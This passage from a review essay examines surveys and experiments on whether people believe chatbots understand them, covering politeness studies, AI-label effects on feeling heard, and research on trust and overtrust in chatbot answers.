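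Half of the users in the Elon survey thought the models they use are smarter than them. The YouGov figures suggest that a user who says this may mean that ChatGPT knows more facts than they do, which is true, and not that it understands their questions as a clever friend would.

### Why the surveys seem to clash

According to survey headlines, most people think AI is conscious, people are not convinced it has intentions, and nearly half think chatbots look up their answers in a database. People may hold some inconsistent views, but much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what pollsters asked, whom they asked, and how they counted the answers.

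Verasight's *Seven in ten say animals, nature, or robots can experience feelings* (2026) reports that 68 per cent of 1,000 adults surveyed in May 2026 agreed that "non-human entities (e.g., animals, nature, or robots) experience feelings". The question is an extreme case because it groups robots with animals and nature, so someone certain that cows feel pain and that robots feel nothing would have to agree. The figure is therefore almost no evidence of what people think about robots, but an article about AI could easily cite it.

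| Survey | What people had to judge | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSRS | Whether the model they use most acts like it understands them | 500 users of language models | 70% yes, or 40% without "a small amount of the time" |
| Verasight | Whether their main AI assistant has intentions | 353 adults, apparently all users of AI for emotional support | 37% yes, 47% no |
| University of Waterloo | How capable ChatGPT is of subjective experience | 300 adults | Two-thirds above the lowest rating |
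| Eom and colleagues | Whether generative AI can tell right from wrong | American public | 20% yes |
| Verasight | Whether animals, nature or robots experience feelings | 1,000 adults | 68% agree |

Survey answers can depend heavily on the verb in the question. People can answer a question about what a chatbot "acts like" by describing its behaviour, but when the question uses "has" or "is", they have to say what they think is really there. In the Elon survey, 43 per cent of users said that their model acts like it makes moral judgements about right and wrong at least a small amount of the time. In Eom and colleagues' survey, only 20 per cent of the public said that generative AI can tell right from wrong. The difference in wording is an obvious possible reason for the gap, but it may not explain all of it, because the surveys were more than a year apart and one of them left out non-users.

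The tense of a question also matters. SSRS asked half of the Elon sample what language models were likely to do in the next decade, and 40 per cent said the models were likely to develop their own identity and goals. Someone can believe this and still be sure that today's chatbots have neither. Answers about what AI "could" do or be show even less about what people think of today's chatbots, because respondents need only think something is possible.

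The same opinions can produce very different percentages depending on where a survey sets the cut-off for understanding. In a hypothetical sample of 100 users, 30 think that chatbots don't understand anything in any sense. Another 40 think that chatbots understand questions well enough to give suitable answers, but no more than that. A further 20 think that chatbots also grasp what words mean, as people do, but feel nothing, and the remaining 10 think that chatbots sympathise with them too. If a pollster asks whether chatbots understand to any degree, 70 per cent will say yes. The figure falls to 30 per cent if the question is whether chatbots know what words mean in the way that people do, and to 10 per cent if it is whether chatbots feel for the user.

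Surveys also differ in whether they let people say they don't know. In the Elon survey, 24 per cent didn't know whether their model acts like it makes moral judgements, a larger share than chose either "much of the time" or "some of the time" alone. On a scale from 1 to 100, such people have to pick a number, and every number except the lowest counts as attributing some consciousness.

None of these surveys asked people whether chatbots understand language, with the different senses of "understand" spelled out. A pollster could fairly easily ask separately whether a chatbot usually gives replies that fit the question, whether it knows what the words mean, and whether it feels anything when a user tells it bad news. The pollster would also have to ask the same people how often they use chatbots. All of the samples are American, and people may well talk about minds in machines differently in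 countries where they use and trust AI more.

### Metaphors in people's own words

Surveys can get around the problem of wording by letting people describe AI in their own words. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng and co-authors collected about 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans over a year. They used language models to score each metaphor for how humanlike, warm and competent it made AI seem. For example, "tool" gets a low score for human likeness and "thief" a higher one.

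Over the year, the metaphors became 34 per cent more humanlike on the study's measure and 41 per cent warmer, but they implied less competence. This does not fit well with the idea that people who humanise AI are overrating what it can do. Functional understanding is a form of competence, so if people came to see AI as more humanlike because they thought it understood them better in this sense, the competence scores should have risen too. Across individual metaphors, human likeness had a weak positive correlation with warmth (0.17) and practically none with competence (−0.07).

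People can also use a metaphor without believing it literally. Those who call AI a thief are usually complaining that companies trained it on other people's work without paying, but the scoring method doesn't distinguish this use of the word from a sincere belief that the system has bad intentions. The question was also about AI in general, so some respondents may have had self-driving cars or image generators in mind.

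The study provides some evidence of a link between how people see AI and whether they want it. The metaphors and their scores together accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how far people trusted AI, and a similar share of the variation in their willingness to adopt it. Warmth predicted both. This association is stronger than most of those that Tully and colleagues found between AI literacy and receptivity. But warmth is a judgement about whether something is friendly and well disposed, and people feel it toward things that they don't think understand language. A man who calls ChatGPT a friend because it saves him an hour of paperwork every evening will count as seeing it as humanlike and warm, and he will probably go on using it whatever he thinks it understands.

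## Experiments on treating machines as people

People who thank a chatbot seem to think it understands them. Psychologists began testing that kind of inference in the early 1990s, using computers that could do almost nothing with language. Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves, Youngme Moon and others at Stanford University called their research programme "computers are social actors", or CASA. Reeves and Nass gathered the results in *The Media Equation* (1996), whose title refers to the idea that "media equals real life", meaning that people respond to computers and televisions just as they do to other people.

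### The politeness experiment

A student whose teacher asks "How did I do?" will usually give a kinder answer than one who hears the same question from a stranger. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are People Polite to Computers?*, tested whether people extend this courtesy to a machine. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment and describes the procedure:

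1. A student sits at a desktop computer, which displays 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date. The experimenter says that the computer picks facts to suit the student's knowledge, but everyone sees the same 20.
2. The computer sets a multiple-choice test of 12 questions.
3. The computer marks the test. It tells every student that they got the same eight questions right, and it praises its own teaching with remarks such as "this computer performed extremely well".
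4. The student rates the session on 21 items, with adjectives such as "helpful", "fair" and "warm". Some students do this on the same computer, some on an identical computer in another room, and some on paper.

Students who rated the computer on that same computer gave it an average score of 5.6, against 4.5 from those who rated it on the other computer. Their ratings also varied less, as one would expect if some of them were holding back criticism. Nass, Moon and Carney ran the experiment with 30 people using text, and got the same result with 30 more using computers that spoke.

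The text-based computer gave the students little reason to imagine it had a mind. It had no face or voice, called itself "this computer" instead of "I", and never mentioned feelings. The students used computers daily, and many wrote their own programs. They firmly denied having been polite to a machine. *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) describes people in such experiments as behaving "as if" computers deserved human treatment while knowing that they do not.

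### Habit without belief

*Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) explains the politeness as a habit. When a computer uses words, responds to its user and does a job that people usually do, such as teaching, the user follows rules learned with other people without stopping to ask whether they apply. Similarly, a customer might answer a waiter's "Enjoy your meal" with "You too" without believing that the waiter is about to eat.

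Nass and Moon contrast this with anthropomorphism, which they define narrowly as a "thoughtful, sincere belief" that an object has human characteristics. They argue that anthropomorphism can't explain their results, since the participants had no such belief. Make-believe, which could produce politeness without belief, also seems an unlikely explanation, because people who are pretending usually know it and these participants didn't think they were being polite.

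In a passage that Heyselaar quotes, Reeves and Nass write that "it is belief, not disbelief, that is automatic". They argue that human brains evolved in a world where anything that behaved socially was alive, so people at first accept a social machine as real. A belief that lasts only until somebody asks about it is weak support for the popularity argument, because it doesn't show what users think when they consider the question. A cinemagoer may likewise flinch when a train rushes toward the camera without thinking that the train will hit them.

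Other experiments in the programme showed that small cues can trigger a social response. Nass, Fogg and Moon asked 56 students to rank 12 items by their importance for surviving in a desert. Each student then exchanged views with a computer and ranked the items again. Students who were told they would receive the same evaluation as the computer felt more like its teammates, found its information better and friendlier, and moved their rankings closer to the computer's. Calling the student and the computer the "blue team" had no effect.

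The students may have felt some team spirit, but they also had a practical reason to take the computer's suggestions seriously, because they would share a mark with it. The questionnaires covered cooperation, similarity and the quality of the information. The paper reports no measure of whether students thought the computer understood them, so its statement that users "know" better relies on the researchers' assumption about what such users believe.

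People don't treat machines exactly as they treat each other. *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century* (Lombard and Xu, 2021) mentions an experiment in which some participants laughed when a robot greeted them, which people rarely do when a person says hello. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) found that people tried harder to make a good impression on an interviewer they thought was human than on one they thought was a computer.

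Social behaviour towards a machine can come from a low opinion of it. *Who Accommodates Whom?* (2026) describes earlier research in which people copied a computer's sentence structures more than they copied a human partner's. The researchers attributed this to people making more allowances for a partner they think is less capable. On this account, users accommodate the computer because they worry that it won't understand them, though an observer might take their behaviour as a sign that they think it understands them well.

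### Heyselaar's replication

Heyselaar repeated the text version of the politeness experiment in 2022 with 132 participants from Radboud University in the Netherlands, leaving out the group that answered on paper. The effect had gone:

| | Original study (20 participants in these two groups) | Heyselaar (132 participants) |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating on the same computer | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Average rating on a different computer | 4.5 | 5.7 |
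| Variation in ratings on the same computer | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Variation in ratings on a different computer | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The original gap was about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for an experiment of this kind. The figures Heyselaar reports for the new experiment are compatible with a gap of up to roughly a third of a standard deviation. People may therefore still be a little polite to desktop computers, but far less than the original experiment found.

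Heyselaar attributes the effect to novelty. Few homes had internet access in the early 1990s, and even daily computer users mostly typed documents and e-mails, so a computer that taught them and commented on their answers was a new experience. Later experiments found the effect with voice navigation in 2005 and with a lost robot that asked for help in 2016, but not with a text chatbot in 2003 or robots in 2021. This pattern gives the explanation some support, though it is easy to decide after the fact which machines were still novel.

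The equal ratings could have other explanations. Heyselaar points out that people now expect computers to share data, so participants might have been equally polite in both rooms. This is hard to exclude because the ratings were about as high as those from the polite group in the original study. The Dutch participants may also have cared less about facts on American teenagers. With only ten people in each group, the original researchers could have found an exaggerated difference by luck, although their voice experiment makes pure luck less likely.

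Whichever explanation is right, the replication makes social behaviour towards computers weaker evidence of what people believe about them. Nass and Moon maintain that the Stanford students were polite without believing that computers have feelings. If so, the politeness could disappear without anyone changing their mind about computers.

The result may not carry over to chatbots, but *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) argues that LLMs are still new enough to produce the effect and that they give people stronger social cues than a desktop computer could. The novelty will fade as people get used to chatbots, while the social cues depend on how companies design them.

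### How design prompts social behaviour

Researchers use "social cue" for any feature of a machine that people associate with a person. Lombard and Xu think that a face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice, or a humanlike or animal-like shape is enough on its own to make people respond socially. They put language among the weaker cues because its effect depends heavily on wording. Informal and friendly language, fillers such as "um", and a machine's references to itself produce stronger responses than formal, cold language. In their example, a bottle labelled "drink me" may seem more sociable than one labelled "drink it".

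Voice has a particularly strong effect. In an experiment that Lombard and Xu describe, people thought that a computer with a female voice knew more about love and relationships, while one with a male voice knew more about technical subjects. *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* (1993), an early paper from the Stanford programme, reports that people treated different voices as distinct agents. They also judged praise of a computer more valid when it seemed to come from another computer than from the computer itself, as they would with people.

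A machine's name and manner can also lead people to respond to it as they would to a person. Lombard and Xu cite a study in which researchers gave one robot a German name and another a Turkish name, and participants judged the robot that seemed to share their nationality more favourably. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?* (1995), Nass, Moon and colleagues used a few simple cues to give computers dominant or submissive "personalities". The 48 participants responded to these as people do to similar human personalities, including by preferring one like their own.

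Chatbots combine many of these features. Claude has a human name, ChatGPT can speak in a choice of voices, and both write "I" and express sympathy. Suppose a company changes its chatbot's usual opening from "Three hotels match" to "Great question! I've found three hotels I think you'll love". More users will probably say thank you, even though the model is no better at understanding hotels and the users may think exactly what they thought before. The number of thank-yous depends partly on how the greeting is worded, so an increase isn't enough to show that the public has become more deluded.

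This example is only an extrapolation, because most of the experiments behind Lombard and Xu's list used robots or older software. They also ranked language low in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Millions of people now hold long typed conversations with chatbots that have no face, body or voice, so fluent language on its own may be a much stronger cue than it seemed then.

A company can also tell users plainly that they are talking to AI. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* (2026) points out that this leaves the humanlike cues in place, though it may change how people interpret them. Experimenters can test whether it does by giving people the same words and changing only what people are told about the source.

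### The same reply with a different label

In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, Yin and colleagues (2024) compared the effects of a message's real source and its stated source. Participants received a response from a human or an AI and were told which it was, sometimes falsely, according to the science news site Labroots (2024). AI-written messages made people feel more "heard" than human-written ones did. The researchers describe feeling heard as feeling understood, validated and valued. But people felt less heard when they thought a message came from AI.

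*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025) summarizes what appears to be this experiment, and reports that people felt equally understood by humans and by AI when the labels were true. This suggests that the gain from AI-written wording and the loss from the label "AI" were about the same size. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a human's reply with a true label scores 5.0, that AI-written wording adds 0.5 and that the label "AI" subtracts 0.5. An AI reply then scores 5.5 if people think a human wrote it, and 5.0 if they know the truth. A human's reply that people mistake for AI scores 4.5.

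Rubin and colleagues (2025) simplified the design by giving everyone AI-written replies and varying only the label. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026) reports that people found the replies more empathetic when they were labeled as human-written. Among people who saw the "human" label, those who suspected AI had edited the reply found it less empathetic.

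Attributing advice to AI makes a modest difference to how people rate it in the one case with detailed figures. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), 1,050 people rated medical advice attributed to a human, to AI or to both. The "AI" label lowered ratings of empathy by 0.27 standard deviations. This means that a randomly chosen person who saw "human" would give a higher empathy rating than one who saw "AI" about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the label made no difference.

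These results are some evidence against the idea that people think chatbots understand them as a person would. If participants had thought so, the same reply should not have made them feel less understood once they learned it came from AI.

Part of the drop may be unrelated to understanding. In the medical study, the label lowered ratings of reliability by about as much as ratings of empathy. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite being perceived as AI* (2026) reports that people who discussed their beliefs with an LLM found it less neutral and more of a threat to their freedom when they thought it was AI than when they thought it was human. So some participants may give lower ratings to anything labeled AI. The label in the medical study did not affect how comprehensible people found the advice, which fits Stone and Stojnić's view that readers can take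 words in their ordinary sense whatever they think about the author.

The equal scores under true labels show that people can feel understood by something they know to be a program. This doesn't establish that they think the program understands them, since people also say that a song understands them when it puts their troubles into words. None of these experiments, as reported, included a question about whether the AI had really understood.

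In a pilot study for *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) surveyed 199 employed Americans and confirmed that people expect AI to have less capacity than humans for empathy and for judging others harshly. They then ran six studies, with 3,341 participants in total, on support after minor unpleasant experiences such as a rude remark. People worried less about what the supporter thought of them when the supporter was AI, and felt better as a result. AI also exceeded people's expectations of empathy by more than humans did, which made its support seem more effective.

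If Raveendhran and Foulk are right, some people find a chatbot comforting because they think it feels less than a person does. A man who has embarrassed himself at work may prefer to tell ChatGPT about it because he doesn't think it will form a low opinion of him. On the popularity argument, his choice would be a sign that he takes ChatGPT for an understanding listener. But the studies compared expectations of AI with expectations of humans, so they don't show how many people think AI has no feelings at all.

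People don't always choose AI's replies, even when they think well of them. In *People choose to receive human empathy*, participants who could choose the source of empathy tended to choose a human, even though they rated AI's empathy higher.

### Videos about companions, tools and machines

The label experiments changed what people believed about who had written a message. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to change what people believe about LLMs themselves. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch one of three videos or none. The participants knew little about AI, but 86 per cent had used ChatGPT at least a few times.

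The researchers based the three videos, each less than five minutes long, on Dennett's three stances. The "machine" video explained how a model predicts the next word. The "tool" video listed tasks and gave tips for writing requests. The "companion" video took the intentional stance. It said that LLMs had learned "to understand users better", compared talking to one with talking to a close friend who "truly cares about you", and called LLMs "social and intelligent beings".

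Participants then rated how capable LLMs are of 40 things, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired, on a scale from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). Chen and colleagues sorted these into three groups by statistical analysis:

| Capacities | Average rating after the companion video | Average rating in the other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as knowing and remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
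| Emotional, a group that also includes having intentions and free will | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each and left the physiological ratings unchanged. The machine and tool videos did not noticeably change the ratings. Some of the increase may have come from viewers following instructions, because the researchers told them to use what they had just learned in the video. But the effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the companion video had mentioned, so viewers were not simply repeating what they had heard.

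People who watched no video still gave LLMs fairly high ratings for cognitive capacities, which is some of the better evidence that users credit chatbots with something like functional understanding. People rated emotional capacities, which are closer to felt understanding, near the bottom of the scale, even right after hearing that an LLM is like a friend who cares.

People who had watched the companion video thought LLMs had more of a mind than those who had watched the tool video did, but they trusted LLM results less (4.31 versus 4.77 on a seven-point scale).

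In August 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and ten of the capacities, and the companion video had much the same effect. They also measured reliance this time, by having participants answer eight hard factual questions, each with a reply from a fictitious chatbot called Theta. Half of the replies were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One reply stated that more people have visited the bottom of the Mariana Trench than the Moon, but ended by saying that visits to the Moon are more common.

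People gave the same answer as Theta 77 per cent of the time after the companion video, 75 after the machine video, 74 after the tool video and 76 after no video. These differences are small enough to be chance, so a video that raised people's opinion of an LLM's mind didn't make them agree with Theta more often. The machine video didn't change that opinion, but it did make people more careful with self-contradictory replies. They agreed with these 57 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for all participants.

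Chen and colleagues also compared the two samples. Ratings for the five cognitive capacities that both groups judged fell from 5.58 in November 2024 to 5.22 in August 2025, while ratings for the emotional ones barely changed. Chatbots gained many users in those nine months, so people's opinions of their minds did not rise with their popularity. The comparison is rough because the researchers screened the first sample by knowledge of AI and the second by how often people used LLMs.

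### From one session to daily use

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, and the researchers measured the effects straight away. Chen and colleagues' participants spent a median of 14 minutes on the first study if they watched a video. Nearly all of them had a university degree, and all were paid volunteers from an online platform. They had no stake in whether Theta was right about the Moon. A person who asks a chatbot about chest pain has much more at stake. They may think harder about what the chatbot can understand, or be too frightened to think about it.

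Working with a chatbot's replies can change how people rate LLMs within a single session. In the second study, people who had watched the companion video rated LLMs' cognitive capacities 5.41 on average if they had already worked with Theta's replies, and 5.83 if they had not yet seen them. The tool group showed a similar drop. But Theta contradicted itself in half of its replies, far more often than current chatbots do, so a good chatbot might have had the opposite effect.

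Heyselaar describes a longer study in which people talked to the chatbot Mitsuku over three weeks. They were enthusiastic at first, but their ratings of its intimacy, believability and likability fell with each conversation. Mitsuku was much weaker than today's chatbots, and users may have tired of its limited conversation. Someone who has talked to ChatGPT every day for a year has had more time than any of these participants to notice its mistakes and to grow fond of it.

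## Experiments on trust and overtrust

Believing a chatbot's answers carries risks that thanking it does not, such as taking the wrong medicine. Researchers often warn that people who see a machine as humanlike will trust it too much. If so, overtrust might be a sign that users think chatbots understand them. Overtrust means trusting a system more than its reliability warrants, so an experimenter must measure both how much people trust the system and how often it is right.

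### How to measure overtrust

Suppose a chatbot answers five questions, and a user estimates how likely each answer is to be right:

| Answer | User's confidence | Was it right? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | Yes |
| B | 90% | No |
| C | 85% | Yes |
| D | 80% | No |
| E | 70% | Yes |

The user's average confidence is 84 per cent, but only three of the five answers, or 60 per cent, are right. The user is therefore overconfident by 24 percentage points.

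The same figures show whether the user can tell right answers from wrong ones. There are six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the user is more confident in the right answer in three of them. That gives a score of 0.5, which is no better than chance. A user who was always more confident in the right answer would score 1. If the user in the example took 24 points off every estimate, their average confidence would equal the chatbot's accuracy, but they would still score 0.5.

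Other experimenters give people wrong answers and watch whether they accept them. This is closer to real life but harder to interpret, because people who accept a wrong answer aren't necessarily gullible. If a chatbot is right 95 times in 100 and a user working alone is right 60 times, the user does best by following it every time, even though this means accepting five wrong answers.

### What people think chatbots know

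In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used both measures from the example. They showed 301 Americans answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all now old models, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. On the multiple-choice questions, participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

Participants were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring between 0.59 and 0.60 when they read the models' ordinary explanations. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers, which participants couldn't see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. So the probabilities contained information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations didn't convey it.

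Long explanations made people more confident than short ones did, but no better at spotting errors. Confidence fell when an explanation began with "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues estimated that people's judgements would become more accurate on both measures if the wording always matched the model's own probability. People seem to have read the explanations as they would a textbook or an exam script, taking detail as a sign of knowledge and hedging as a sign of doubt. They could do this without any opinion on whether a model understands what it outputs.

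The overconfidence may be partly due to the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions whose answers ranged from very doubtful to very certain, which meant including more doubtful ones than the models usually gave. GPT-3.5 got 55 per cent of its set right. Someone who expected its usual accuracy would have been overconfident in the experiment but perhaps not in everyday use.

Participants also had little choice but to defer to the model. They gave the same answer as the model 82 per cent of the time on the multiple-choice questions. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, whereas the model's answer was right 39 per cent of the time.

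### Intelligence, feelings and advice

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, tested whether people who credit a chatbot with a mind follow its advice more. They measured both in the same 410 American adults in the summer of 2024. Each participant answered 40 questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has more people. After each answer, they saw what they thought was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants, and about 62 per cent of it was right, the same as participants scored without advice.

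Participants also rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on consciousness and on 20 other capacities. Ten of these were about intelligence, such as knowing, reasoning and communicating, and ten were about experience, such as fear and happiness. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. For consciousness, 43 per cent of participants chose the lowest possible rating.

When the advice contradicted their first answer, participants switched 58 per cent of the time. The ratings related to switching as follows:

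- People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took its advice more often. Among those who gave it almost no capacity for experience, a rating 10 points higher for intelligence went with about 3 percentage points more switching.
- People who gave it higher ratings for experience took its advice somewhat less often.
- People who thought it more conscious did not take its advice more often. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.10), and the data were about 50 times more likely if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one.

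A person can therefore rely on a chatbot's advice without believing it has a mind, and those who do believe it has one seem to rely on the advice no more than others. Chen and colleagues' companion video also supports this, since it led people to attribute more of a mind to an LLM but not to agree more with its answers. Colombatto and colleagues only measured beliefs, whereas Chen and colleagues changed them, so the two studies together are better evidence than either alone.

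People who thought ChatGPT was more conscious also said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they didn't act on that advice more. From a questionnaire alone, it would have seemed that believing ChatGPT is conscious leads people to rely on it.

The study also found that people who used chatbots more often did not rate ChatGPT as more conscious, contrary to the earlier survey by Colombatto and Fleming, and did not take its advice more often. Ratings of consciousness rose with use of companion apps such as Replika, but users of those apps took ChatGPT's advice less often than other people did.

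Participants didn't overtrust the advice by much, if at all. When two equally good judges disagree on a question with two possible answers, each is equally likely to be right, so switching half the time doesn't lower expected accuracy. Final answers were 63 per cent correct, practically the same as before the advice. The task also involved only impersonal facts, and someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave their husband may care much more about whether it has feelings.

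Nobody asked these participants whether ChatGPT understands language, but the intelligence ratings measure something fairly close to functional understanding. The results are therefore compatible with people relying on a chatbot because they think it understands in that sense.

### Do humanlike cues raise trust?

The clearest case of a humanlike manner raising trust is in Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify*. Liao and Sundar told 477 participants that they were helping to test an AI health assistant. Each participant picked a question from a list and received a false answer, written in a style that was more conversational for some participants than for others. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a Penn State University news article). Participants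 found the false information more credible when the style was more conversational.

Liao and Sundar also tested ways to counter this. Some participants saw a small warning icon, some had to click a button to check the answer, some could choose whether to click it, and some got neither. The icon alone didn't help. People who clicked found the answer less credible, and nearly half of those who had the choice clicked. Some of them may have been suspicious already, which would make the optional button look more effective than it was.

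It isn't clear why the conversational style worked. In the journal abstract, Liao and Sundar propose that it stops people from thinking of machines as mechanical and incapable of judgement. In the abstract for an earlier conference paper on the experiment, they instead pointed to "social presence", the sense of being with somebody. Sundar has also said that conversational answers seem tailored to the person's exact question. Tailored answers look better informed, so people could have trusted the answer more because it seemed more accurate, without thinking of the assistant as a person.

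Other experiments found no general rise in trust. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States talk to versions of GPT-4o. The most humanlike version had a name such as Alex, used emojis and slang, varied its response speed, and showed warmth. The least humanlike version had a robot icon and a neutral, factual tone. All participants knew they were talking to an LLM.

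People rated the most humanlike version 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale from machine-like to humanlike, but not significantly more intelligent, competent or conscious. Trust didn't rise everywhere, whether the researchers measured it with questions or with a game played for real money. A design that raised trust in one country could lower it in another.

In an earlier part of the project, 1,100 people in ten countries had a four-minute conversation with a chatbot and then described what had made it seem human or not. About 32 per cent mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24 per cent whether it understood their perspective, and 23 per cent its speed. Fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness, though 75 per cent had rated the chatbot as conscious when asked in a questionnaire. Many users thus seem to care whether a chatbot grasps what they mean, but few seem to think about whether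 it is conscious until someone raises the subject. Frequent AI users were no more likely than infrequent users to find the chatbot humanlike.

Describing AI in humanlike terms also has weak effects. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) invented eight pairs of products, such as two AI tutors or two legal advisers. In each pair, one description used humanlike language and the other avoided it. The 954 participants chose the product they would trust more, or the one they thought would give better results. Overall, they showed no preference for the products described in humanlike language.

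The first of the two main studies had an exception, in the two pairs whose humanlike descriptions used words for thinking, such as "know" or "decide". When asked which product they would trust, people chose the humanlike version of these pairs 57 per cent of the time. This small preference is some evidence that people trust machines more when they credit them with thought. However, these people were choosing between imaginary products after reading fewer than 80 words about each. A description may not even change what people believe. In *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, Brian Stone (2025) gave 529 people news stories that described LLMs in humanlike or computational terms, and found no difference in the mental capacities they ascribed to LLMs.

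These results look less contradictory once we separate the things that researchers call trust. Believing a claim about ginger, preferring one tutoring app to another and risking money in a game are different decisions, and a friendly manner could easily affect one and not the others. The cues also affect different judgements. A name and some emojis made GPT-4o seem more human but no more competent, and in Colombatto and colleagues' study the ratings that correlated with taking advice were those of intelligence. Plausibly, humanlike cues increase reliance on factual answers mainly when they make the answers seem better informed, but no single experiment has tested this across all the kinds of cue.

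### Accepting wrong answers

People can overtrust an answer without holding any belief about a chatbot at all. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 medical questions from a website where doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3 answer them as well. Four physicians judged 56 per cent of GPT-3's answers to be of high accuracy and 44 per cent to be of low accuracy. The researchers then showed a selection of answers to 96 members of the public without revealing who or what had written them:

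| Source of the answer | Share of answers judged valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctors | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Participants judged 87 per cent of the low-accuracy answers valid, though the physicians had doubts about those answers. The participants didn't know that a chatbot was involved, so their judgments didn't depend on what they thought chatbots understand. In a companion experiment, people who tried to guess the source were right only about half the time. If the participants judging validity assumed anything about the source, they probably assumed it was a doctor, since the researchers had told them to imagine asking their own doctor.

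The figures overstate the danger somewhat. An answer counted as low accuracy if most of the physicians rated it "maybe" or worse, so some of these answers were doubtful rather than wrong. Participants were also role-playing as patients, and a person with real chest pain might ask for a second opinion.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how people respond when a source they know is AI gives a wrong answer. They used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first of three experiments, 238 people could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as they worked, and 121 others had no chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to a random half of the puzzles and the tempting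 wrong one to the rest.

People who had a chatbot opened it on just over half of the puzzles, and then followed its answer 93 per cent of the time when it was right and 80 per cent of the time when it was wrong. People without a chatbot solved 46 per cent of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71 per cent when it was set to give right answers and 32 per cent when it was set to give wrong ones.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. But the 80 per cent figure exaggerates how much the chatbot misled people, because many would have thought of the same wrong answer themselves. The drop from 46 to 32 per cent is a better measure of the harm. Shaw and Nave also didn't observe how hard anyone thought, so a person who puzzled over the bat-and-ball problem for five minutes and still said 10 cents would count as having surrendered.

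Averaged over the chatbot's right and wrong answers, people who had one solved about 51 per cent of the puzzles, slightly more than those who worked alone, so relying on it was not a bad policy. The overtrust shows more clearly in their confidence. On a scale from 0 to 100, people with a chatbot rated their confidence in their answers at 77, and people without one at 65. If we read the scale as a percentage, those with a chatbot were overconfident by about 26 points and those without one by about 20, so the chatbot added roughly 6 points to people's existing overconfidence.

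In the third experiment, 450 people did similar puzzles online. Some got 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out after every puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the others. They also followed its right answers slightly more often. So money and feedback made people better at telling when to trust the chatbot. They learned how often its answers were right, but nothing new about whether it understood the puzzles.

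Across the experiments, people who said they trusted AI were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answers, and people who did well on a reasoning test were less likely to. Shaw and Nave didn't ask whether participants thought the chatbot understood anything, so their results can't show whether that belief affected whether they accepted those answers.

### When people discount AI advice

Older research often found too little trust in machines. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it does better than a human forecaster. Other psychologists have found "algorithm appreciation", in which people prefer a computer's judgement to a person's on structured tasks such as estimating numbers.

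The two findings are compatible if people mostly start out willing to rely on a machine and become wary when they notice its errors. Colombatto and colleagues' participants never learned which advice was wrong, and they followed advice as often in the second half of the task as in the first. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected far more wrong answers when they got feedback. In the estimation experiment that In-Mind describes, signs of poor quality were enough to reduce an explanation's influence. Outside the laboratory, people often miss a chatbot's mistakes because they ask it about things they don't know. Users who never check its answers have no reason to become much more careful, as they might if they caught it inventing a book.

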